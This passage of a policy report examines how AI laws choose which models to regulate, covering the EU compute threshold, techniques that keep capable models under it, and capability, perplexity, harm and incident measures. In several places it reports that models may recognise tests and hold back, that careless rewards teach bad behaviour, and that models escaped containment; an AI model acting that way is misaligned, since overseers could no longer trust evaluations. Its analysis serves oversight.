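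Both forecasts include some models that the law will not cover and omit others that it may. Some Chinese models will never reach the European market, and it is unclear whether the EU would treat image and video generators as general-purpose models. Companies that substantially modify somebody else's model may acquire duties of their own, but the forecasts leave them out. The database also includes only notable models, so it misses more of them as a threshold falls further behind the largest training runs.

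It is still not possible to tell whether the forecasts are on course, because companies have largely stopped publishing their training compute figures. Epoch AI rated its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models it counted. For many of the rest, it estimated compute from the models' test scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models whose compute it knew. Eight of the 33 had no numerical estimate at the time of the count.

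The situation has since got worse. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) found no company-reported training compute figure for any of the leading models, and almost none of those from the past year had even a rough outside estimate. The estimates that do exist can be off by a factor of up to 30, so a model estimated at 3 × 10^25 FLOP might be well below the EU threshold or well above California's.

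*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) lists training compute among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. The average score in the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the 2025 edition had some different questions and included new companies.

Regulators should know more than the public, since providers have to notify the AI Office. The Office could publish the number of models above the threshold without naming them, and that number alone would let outsiders judge whether the threshold still makes sense. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler (2026) goes further, arguing that companies should have to publish the compute behind each model.

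Regulators still have to take these figures largely on trust. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK had no independent technical means of checking reported compute. Regulators could now use cloud companies' billing records to help check the figures, but these records don't cover a developer's own data centres or show the whole of a training run split between several suppliers.

### Getting a capable model under the threshold

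A threshold on training compute misses a dangerous model if the developer can reach the same capability with less compute, even without trying to avoid the law. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes OLMo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers achieved this mainly by cleaning and selecting the training data.

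By the formula, a model of that size would have to train on about 52 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold. Matching a larger model on several tests doesn't make the smaller one equally capable at everything, and a harmful capability might need the larger model's scale. Even so, a regulator that checked only training compute would have no reason to examine the smaller model.

Developers can also deliberately use techniques that lower the counted compute. Pistillo and Villalobos analysed four of these and estimated how much each could save.

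| Technique | How it works | Estimated effect | Their proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The developer improves a finished model with further, specialised training. | Significant gains once the extra training reaches about 14% of the original compute | Count the extra training if it exceeds 15% |
| Reuse, including distillation | A new model learns from an existing one, for example from its answers. | Up to about ten times less compute | Allow for the saving when applying the threshold |
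| Model expansion | The developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. | 20% to 76% less compute | The same |
| More compute at run time | The model works longer on each answer. | 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can replace a hundredfold increase in training | Take run-time compute into account |

These estimates are rough, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, because they come from experiments designed for other purposes. Some of the loopholes are also easier for lawmakers to close than others.

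Under the 2023 US order, a company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, add 2 × 10^25 of fine-tuning and argue that the model was still below the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 prevents this by counting later fine-tuning along with the original training run, and the EU's threshold applies to the "cumulative" amount of compute.

Distillation is a bigger problem. If it cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of ten, a company could match a model that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP with one that used 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. DeepSeek distilled V3 partly from another of its models, R1, and the budget left out the compute used to train R1.

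Casper and colleagues would count all the compute the developer used to produce the final system, including the compute used to train any "teacher" model. The European Commission's draft guidelines of 2025 also counted teacher models, but guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum did not. A company that uses a rival's model as a teacher would have to estimate how much compute the rival used, and would have an incentive to estimate low.

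They also propose a separate threshold for cost. A developer could stay under a compute threshold by using text written by people, which is expensive but takes no compute, or under a cost threshold by using text written by other models, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute. Staying under both would be harder. To avoid discouraging safety work, they would let developers leave out any activity that only reduces risk, provided an auditor can check the claim.

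Compute at run time is the hardest to deal with, because the developer may not control it. Months after the provider has reported a model's training compute, a customer can often make the model more capable by letting it work longer or by running many copies. Cost limits this when millions of people use a model every day, but it is a much weaker limit on a criminal group that needs a single good answer and can spend thousands of dollars on it.

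### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of these thresholds accept most of this. Pistillo and Villalobos call compute thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", and want to fix them. In their account, a threshold only selects models for closer attention, and the tests that follow show whether a model is dangerous. It is acceptable for such a filter to catch some harmless models, because an unnecessary evaluation costs little compared with a training run on this scale.

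Using compute only as a filter deals well with the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but poorly with the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, since nobody examines a model below the threshold. The EU has a partial remedy because the Commission can designate such a model, but California has none. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside SB 53 however dangerous it proves to be, so compute in California decides who has duties, not just which models get a closer look.

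In a conversion clause, training compute can only help select the models that a new duty should cover, because it doesn't show whether a company kept its voluntary commitment.

### The dispute over updating the EU threshold

EU lawmakers expected the 10^25 threshold to go out of date. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change it "when necessary" so that it reflects "the state of the art". The Commission can do this with a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

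The threshold quickly became outdated. When negotiators settled the Act in December 2023, the largest models that Epoch AI lists were GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, so the threshold was just below the leading models. The largest known training run is now Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the threshold. Companies have probably done larger runs since, but no one outside them knows the size of those runs.

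Pressure to change the threshold grew in early 2025, after DeepSeek said it had built a leading model at a fraction of the usual cost. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Pinsent Masons that many models were probably above the threshold already, and that DeepSeek had shown how developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He said the threshold "should be adjusted over time", but his first point is a reason to raise it, so that it covers fewer models, and his second is a reason to lower it, so that it covers powerful models trained with less compute.

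In July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The French developer Mistral had two models on Epoch's list, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded both. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the subject separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

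The following February, the legal publisher MLex obtained an internal Commission note on the rules the Commission planned to write in 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. The Commission had lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, although those criteria matter more as the compute figure becomes less reliable.

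Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold and tens of models were likely to cross it in the coming months. The AI Omnibus of July 2026 amended many parts of the Act but left Article 51 unchanged. Enforcement began that August with the original threshold, and no public sign of a delegated act to change it has appeared since.

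The Commission may have good reasons for waiting. Companies had spent a year preparing for a threshold of 10^25, and a change just before enforcement would have rewarded those that had not prepared. Of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a figure, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 exceed 10^26, so a tenfold increase would have released nearly all of them from the stricter duties. An unnecessarily low threshold also does less harm when providers can argue for an exemption. But the Commission hasn't publicly given these reasons, and the law doesn't require it to give any.

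### Why a power to revise has not been enough

Since August 2024, the Commission has had the power to change the training compute threshold without new legislation, but nothing requires it to do so. Its spokesperson has said that the threshold should change.

Article 51 leaves the purpose of the threshold unclear, which is part of the difficulty. If the aim is to regulate the leading models, the threshold should rise with the compute used to train them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute grows fivefold each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations would rise to 1.25 × 10^27 in three years. The threshold should instead fall as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to regulate any model as capable as the leaders of 2023. For example, if developers needed only a third as much compute each year for the same capability, the threshold should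 drop to 3.7 × 10^23 after three years.

Those two answers differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The words "state of the art" support raising the threshold, but the article also requires the Commission to consider "algorithmic improvements", which are a reason to lower it. The Commission could therefore justify a change in either direction, and could as easily justify leaving the threshold alone. Lawmakers would have helped the Commission more by stating which models they wanted to cover.

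The lack of a review date in Article 51 also means that nobody can show the Commission is late. By contrast, an older EU law on pesticides and disinfectants required the Commission to adopt criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and an EU court ruled in December 2015 that the Commission had broken the law. A government that sued over Article 51 would first have to prove that a change had become necessary.

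Sweden won its case, but the Commission adopted the criteria only in September 2017. A threshold for AI would be out of date after a delay like that, so a deadline should come with a default that applies if it is missed. In California, by contrast, a department reviews the threshold every year but cannot change it.

Raising the threshold once wouldn't work for long either. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. If training compute grows fivefold a year, in about 17 months the largest runs would exceed the new threshold by as much as they exceed the old one today, so the periodic review is the more valuable half of the proposal.

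One possible default is a threshold that adjusts automatically to the size of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Based on Grok 4, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP today. The law could apply the updated threshold each January unless the Commission had already published a different number with reasons.

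A moving threshold would keep the AI Office's workload manageable, but it would work only if companies reported their largest runs honestly. It would also release older models from the stricter duties whenever somebody trained a much bigger one, although a model that can help make a weapon doesn't become safer when a rival uses more compute. Lawmakers would therefore need another way to keep such a model under the stricter duties.

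## Capability and risk as the benchmark

Training compute measures what goes into a model, but the danger depends on what the model can do and who can use it, and compute can be a poor guide to either. For example, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 pointed out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that this is the threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

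A law could measure capability or risk directly instead. Any measure with legal consequences has to pass four tests:

- It tracks what matters, so a worse reading means more danger.
- Different assessors get the same answer about the same model.
- It resists gaming, because companies will change whatever is cheap to change.
- It stays usable as models improve.

A measure can do well on one test and badly on another. Two laboratories could agree on a car's official CO2 figure even while manufacturers exploited the loopholes in the laboratory test. Each of the five main candidates for AI has at least one serious weakness:

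| Candidate | Tracks what matters | Same answer from different assessors | Resists gaming | Stays usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company capability thresholds | Yes, in intention | No | No, because the company writes them | Yes, if somebody revises them |
| Scores on model tests | Partly | Only with a fixed set-up | Partly | Single tests wear out; an index lasts longer |
| Perplexity (how well a model predicts text) | Partly | Only with shared text and units | No | Probably |
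| Estimated probability of harm | Yes | No | No, because the assumptions decide the result | Yes |
| Counts of incidents | Yes, but late | Only with shared definitions | No, because a company can look less hard | Yes |

### Company capability thresholds

The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul contain if-then commitments about dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use weapons of mass destruction. One way to test for this is to have novices simulate the key steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates.

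Even this comparison can be disputed, because the increase can be measured in more than one way. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, or by a factor of two and a half. It would meet a threshold of "doubling the success rate" but not one of "20 percentage points".

Company thresholds are usually much vaguer than either of these. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, compared what three companies' frameworks said about cyberattacks:

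| Framework | Threshold for cyberattacks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | None. An earlier version had said the risk might be serious but left the threshold undecided. | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". | Harm |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. | Capability |
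| OpenAI, "Critical" | Without human help, the model turns unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems into working attacks, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal. | Capability |

Suppose a model can break into a reasonably well-defended network by itself, but its developer offers it only to a few vetted customers. That model would cross OpenAI's "High" threshold. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the developer could argue that so few users cannot add severe harm. Anthropic's framework would have no cyber threshold. A law that required each company to respect its own threshold would therefore treat the same model in three different ways.

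*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes common minimum thresholds, which it calls floors, that an outsider could audit. Companies could still set stricter ones. For misuse, the procedure starts by translating the companies' wording into expected harm. For each kind of attack,

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The assessor estimates expected harm with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. For example, if attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, expected harm rises to $60 million, so the model adds $40 million a year.

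The next step adjusts for exposure, which depends on how the company releases the model. Exposure is set at 1 for a model that anyone can use through the company's servers. If vetting customers cut exposure to 0.1, the added harm in the example would be $4 million. Open weights, which anyone can copy and modify, can raise exposure above 1.

The last step is to find a test that shows when a model has the capability. For cyberattacks, the paper uses a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It rejects another well-known test because leading models already scored about 93% on it.

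| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7, with a smaller budget | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The lowest floor is the point at which a model completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. A model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. This floor is sensible because a move from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is easier to defend as a threshold than an arbitrary score. The law also has to specify which quantity to measure, because GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview (the last two rows) averaged the same number of steps, but Mythos Preview completed three times as many attacks.

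The test conditions matter as much as the threshold. Models succeed more often when they can spend more tokens on the task, and the test results showed no sign of this levelling off. The floor therefore fixes the token budget at 100 million, along with the software around the model and the number of trials. Without a fixed budget, a company could pass by stopping the test early.

However, the proposed rule has a statistical flaw. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the floor, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the paper's chosen interval, Clopper–Pearson, any success meets that requirement. One completion in ten trials gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Requiring a lower end above 1% would fix this, since a model would then need two completions in ten.

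Ten trials are also too few to clear a model. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten and appearing harmless. With 50 trials, that chance falls to 8%. A company that wanted to stay below the floor would have an incentive to run only ten, which is a good reason for someone else to choose the number.

The paper's cyber estimates are much less certain than the test results. They start from an estimate that cybercrime would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI. To keep the harm added by a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion, its developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. But the 90% range for the starting figure is $100 billion to $1 trillion, which puts the permitted exposure anywhere from about 7.5% down to 0.75%. The paper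 presents these numbers as illustrations, and its lowest floor doesn't depend on them.

The same procedure produces no number for biological weapons because the evidence is too limited. For AI that automates AI research, the paper uses the rate of progress instead of expected harm. An assessor measures how fast AI has been improving, fits a trend and checks whether a new model departs from it.

Assessors would be much more likely to agree if they used common floors instead of the companies' own wording. The floors would still need regular revision, since two models had passed the lowest cyber floor three months before the paper came out. The paper therefore proposes higher floors for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets. Nobody can yet enforce any of these floors. SB 53, for example, penalises a company for breaking its own framework, which may not include any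 of them.

### Scores on model tests

Test scores are appealing as a legal measure because anyone can compare them with a threshold, but a test becomes less useful as leading models approach the highest possible score. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, appeared in 2020, when the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, companies then stopped reporting their scores. If a law had relied on MMLU, regulators could have used it to distinguish between leading models for about three years.

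An index made from many tests lasts longer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 73%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still go on one scale, provided that other models link the tests they took. New tests can then replace worn-out ones without breaking the series.

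Epoch AI estimated that the leading models improve by about 0.6 units a year on this scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. On a test where a is 1, a year's improvement would raise a score of 50% to about 65%. A law could set its threshold a stated distance above today's best model, so that it would not have to name a test that may be useless in two years.

But models that score alike on the index can differ in how well they do real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, but the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, so a threshold based on the index would have given them the same duties.

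The tasks came from one employer, so they can't establish which of the two models is better in general, let alone which is more dangerous. But they show that an index can hide a large difference in a particular kind of work. If the law is meant to address whether AI can do research without people, a regulator would learn more from the hand-graded tasks. These cost far more to run, though, and two graders may disagree.

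Another problem is deciding how many times a model has to answer a question correctly. *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Kelly and colleagues at Google in November 2026, has 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the question, the five averaged 86%. If the legal threshold were 90%, all five would pass on a single try, but a model with the average result would fail if it had to be right every time.

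The law should judge dangerous capabilities by a model's best result and safeguards by their worst result, rather than using an average score for either. An attacker can keep trying until something works, so a model that completes a cyberattack on 20% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. With safeguards, one failure may be enough to cause harm, and a safeguard that blocks 98% of dangerous requests has only an 82% chance of blocking ten in a row.

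Different assessors can also get different scores from the same test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists a top success rate of about 20% on all 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, which tests whether models can exploit real software flaws. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset of those tasks, using its internal software. The models, tasks and software all differ, so nobody can tell how much of the gap reflects a better model.

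Companies can manipulate test scores up or down. A company that wants to advertise its model may train it on questions like those in the test. If a high score brings legal duties, the company has a reason to test the model badly, perhaps by denying it useful tools. An independent assessor would have to try seriously to find the most the model can do, and would need the company's help.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues warned in their February 2026 report that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of a recent Claude model often considered that it might be under test.

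A model that considers that it might be in a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. But if it behaves well, the assessor can't easily tell whether it would also do so outside the test. This problem is worst for tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users. It matters less when a model breaks into a simulated network, because a model cannot fake a success. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model might have held back.

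### Perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, who had argued eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies could use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards.

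A language model reads text as tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to the tokens that did come next:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386, which average 1.04. The exponential of 1.04 is about 2.83, so the predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. Researchers usually report the average itself (1.04 here), called loss or log-perplexity, and a lower number means better prediction.

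Companies measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The next main stage is reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards the model for good answers. A limit on perplexity could therefore stop a model's development before it learns to act as an agent. Models are also not about to reach the lowest possible perplexity. There is a lower limit because no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows what it is.

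The loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own test text fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.732. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be. This uncertainty is the measure's main weakness on the first of the four tests, because a legislature would have to set a threshold without knowing what models below it could do.

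Whoever sets a threshold for pretraining loss would have little time to do it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the recent rate, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. At the old rate, it would take about 17 months.

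OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, which keeps the test text out of the training data but means that the two companies' scores can't be compared directly. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's text in March 2023, while GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's. Comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's newest model was far behind a Claude model more than three years older.

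Even a shared text would not be enough, because companies split text into tokens differently. In the example above, the model gave the whole text a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1/64. Imagine three models that give the same text exactly the same total probability but split it differently:

| Number of tokens | Calculation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64^(1/3) | 4 |
| 4 | 64^(1/4) | 2.83 |
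| 6 | 64^(1/6) | 2 |

Models that predict a text equally well can have different perplexities per token if they split the text into different numbers of tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, since every company would count the same characters. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts.

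Pachocki proposed that developers promise not to cross a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. The proposal has two parts of a conversion clause, a threshold and a condition for moving it, but lacks an assessor. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in Altman and Brockman's essay either.

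### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most important is that loss misses everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives the figures:

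| Model | Loss, on its own company's text | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. OpenAI improved o1 and o3 mainly through reinforcement learning, which left their loss almost unchanged.

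Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. Under this limit, a company would gain if its model predicted the test text badly, whereas most worries about test scores concern companies that inflate them. The company could change how it ends pretraining, or train the model partly for a different objective, without making the finished product worse. Customers would object if the company lowered its score on a capability index by selling a weaker model, but they would not object to a worse loss because they never see it.

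Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token that contains one, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but finding subtler ones would require reading the company's training methods and data. It may also be unclear what counts as a trick, since a company can have good reasons to change its tokens or its training objective.

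The third objection is that a cap on pretraining might make models more dangerous, because companies would apply more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. If the developer designs the reward carelessly, this training can teach a model to pursue it by bad means. Kaplan supports the objection with automated tests of four recent Claude models, in which a higher score means more bad behaviour. Scores fell as model size increased, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the tests.

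OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but argues that monitoring models will improve too.

A perplexity limit could still be useful. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download and found that, among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the leading open models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If that result holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that it would hold once companies put all their effort into the other stages.

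Larsen and colleagues support a limit anyway, provided a reasonable third party applies it. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, so capabilities could jump if it ended or one company broke it. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but add measurements taken after training.

### Estimated probability of harm

The public cares about harm, so a law could limit the risk of harm directly. A legislature might prohibit the release of any model with more than a one in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a disaster. Such a limit would apply equally to large and small models and would not go out of date when training methods changed. It would also reflect the effect of safeguards, which a capability threshold does not.

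Most of the data needed to support such a number doesn't exist. An estimate for cyberattacks needs the number of people who would try, their chance of success with and without the model, and the damage when they succeed. It also depends on how well the safeguards work: how often vetting accepts a criminal, how often a monitor misses an attack, and how easily somebody could steal the weights. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* had to assume nearly all of these values.

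Small disagreements about the steps of an attack can produce a large disagreement about the whole attack. Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed. If one assessor gives each step an 80% chance of success and another gives each step 90%, their estimates for the whole attack are 33% and 59%. Both may be honest experts, and a company could pay either of them for an opinion.

Past experience isn't enough to measure the risk of a rare harm. If 20 models have each been in use for a year without a disaster, the annual risk per model could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the risk is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 model-years without a disaster, and the models would have to remain similar throughout. Nuclear engineers also have few disasters to study, but they can estimate risk from the failure records of pumps and valves. Nobody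 has comparable records for the steps of an AI-assisted attack.

A legislature could still require companies to make these estimates and publish their assumptions. An auditor can check, for example, an assumption that vetting stops 99% of criminals. The final probability is too easy to adjust to serve as a trigger by itself.

### Counts of incidents

A clause could make audits compulsory after, say, five serious incidents in a year. Because it would count events that had already happened, nobody would need a theory of capability to apply it. But the count would depend heavily on what people report. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of cybercrime, with losses of $16.6 billion. The estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses behind the harmonised cyber floor is about 30 times larger. The two figures cover different places and kinds of loss, but much of the gap probably comes from crimes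 that victims never reported to the FBI.

The records for AI also lack a reliable way to determine what AI contributed. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email, the chatbot may have made the fraud possible or only saved the criminal ten minutes, so databases might differ on whether the case is counted.

The number of serious incidents has to be divided by how much people use the models. If incidents rise from 10 to 20 while use triples, the rate has fallen by a third. Only the companies know how much people use their models and for what. A new duty to report will also raise the count in its first years, even if nothing has become more dangerous. And a company that searches its logs carefully will report more incidents than one that doesn't look, so a trigger based on the raw count would penalize companies for being careful.

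Small incident counts are also hard to interpret. If a company's models cause four serious incidents a year on average, chance alone will produce two or fewer in about 24% of years. A fall from four to two is therefore weak evidence that its safeguards have improved. Counts work better for frequent harms such as fraud, where there are enough cases to see a trend. When a harm is rare, a single incident is a better reason for an early review than for a verdict on the whole arrangement.

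### Why agreement is hard

Models don't improve evenly across capabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites an outside analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at turning software flaws into working attacks. Its advantage at finding the flaws was less clear. If a regulator measured only one of these skills, its assessment would depend on which one it chose.

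Combining the dimensions requires judging how important each one is. Suppose model A scores 90 on cyberattacks and 40 on biology, while model B scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, B is ahead by 70 to 65. If cyberattacks count double, A is ahead by 73 to 67. No experiment can show which weights are correct, because the choice depends on which harms people most want to avoid. A company will find the weights that favour its own model more convincing.

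Companies also hold most of the data. Outsiders can test released models, but the most capable models may not be released. Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's version of the capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Outsiders could not have found this gap without Anthropic's help, and it is larger than the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

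GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 on the same chart, but Anthropic tested its own models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones. Anthropic had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model. Even a leading developer therefore can't compare its models fairly with its main rival's, and a regulator with fewer specialists would find it harder.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* accepts that outsiders currently can't see what happens inside AI companies. It proposes that the companies report the share of their AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and check such figures. OpenAI has also agreed to host evaluators. Because these arrangements are voluntary, companies still decide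 who may check whether they have crossed a threshold that would bind them.

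## Writing a conversion clause when no measure is agreed

A legislature can write a conversion clause even without an agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. It can let experts decide case by case, combine several imperfect measures, or choose duties that need no measure of capability. It can also choose which companies to cover based on their spending, collect data first, or set a date on which duties start even if no measure has been agreed. A workable clause would probably use more than one of these options.

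### Letting experts decide

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can decide that a model poses systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Better Regulation's *Annex XIII* lists the Act's criteria, which include the model's parameters, training data and compute. In guidance it calls preliminary, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

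The Commission does not appear to have used this power yet. The panel's experts started work only in June 2026. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions no alert or designation. By then the panel had contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment, but it was still deciding what its first projects would cover.

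Companies can reasonably object that they won't know in advance whether the law covers them. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". A company can calculate the compute for its next training run, but it can't predict how a panel will judge the result. Officials could also use such a power to punish a company they dislike or spare one they favour. Expert judgement also requires staff, and the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

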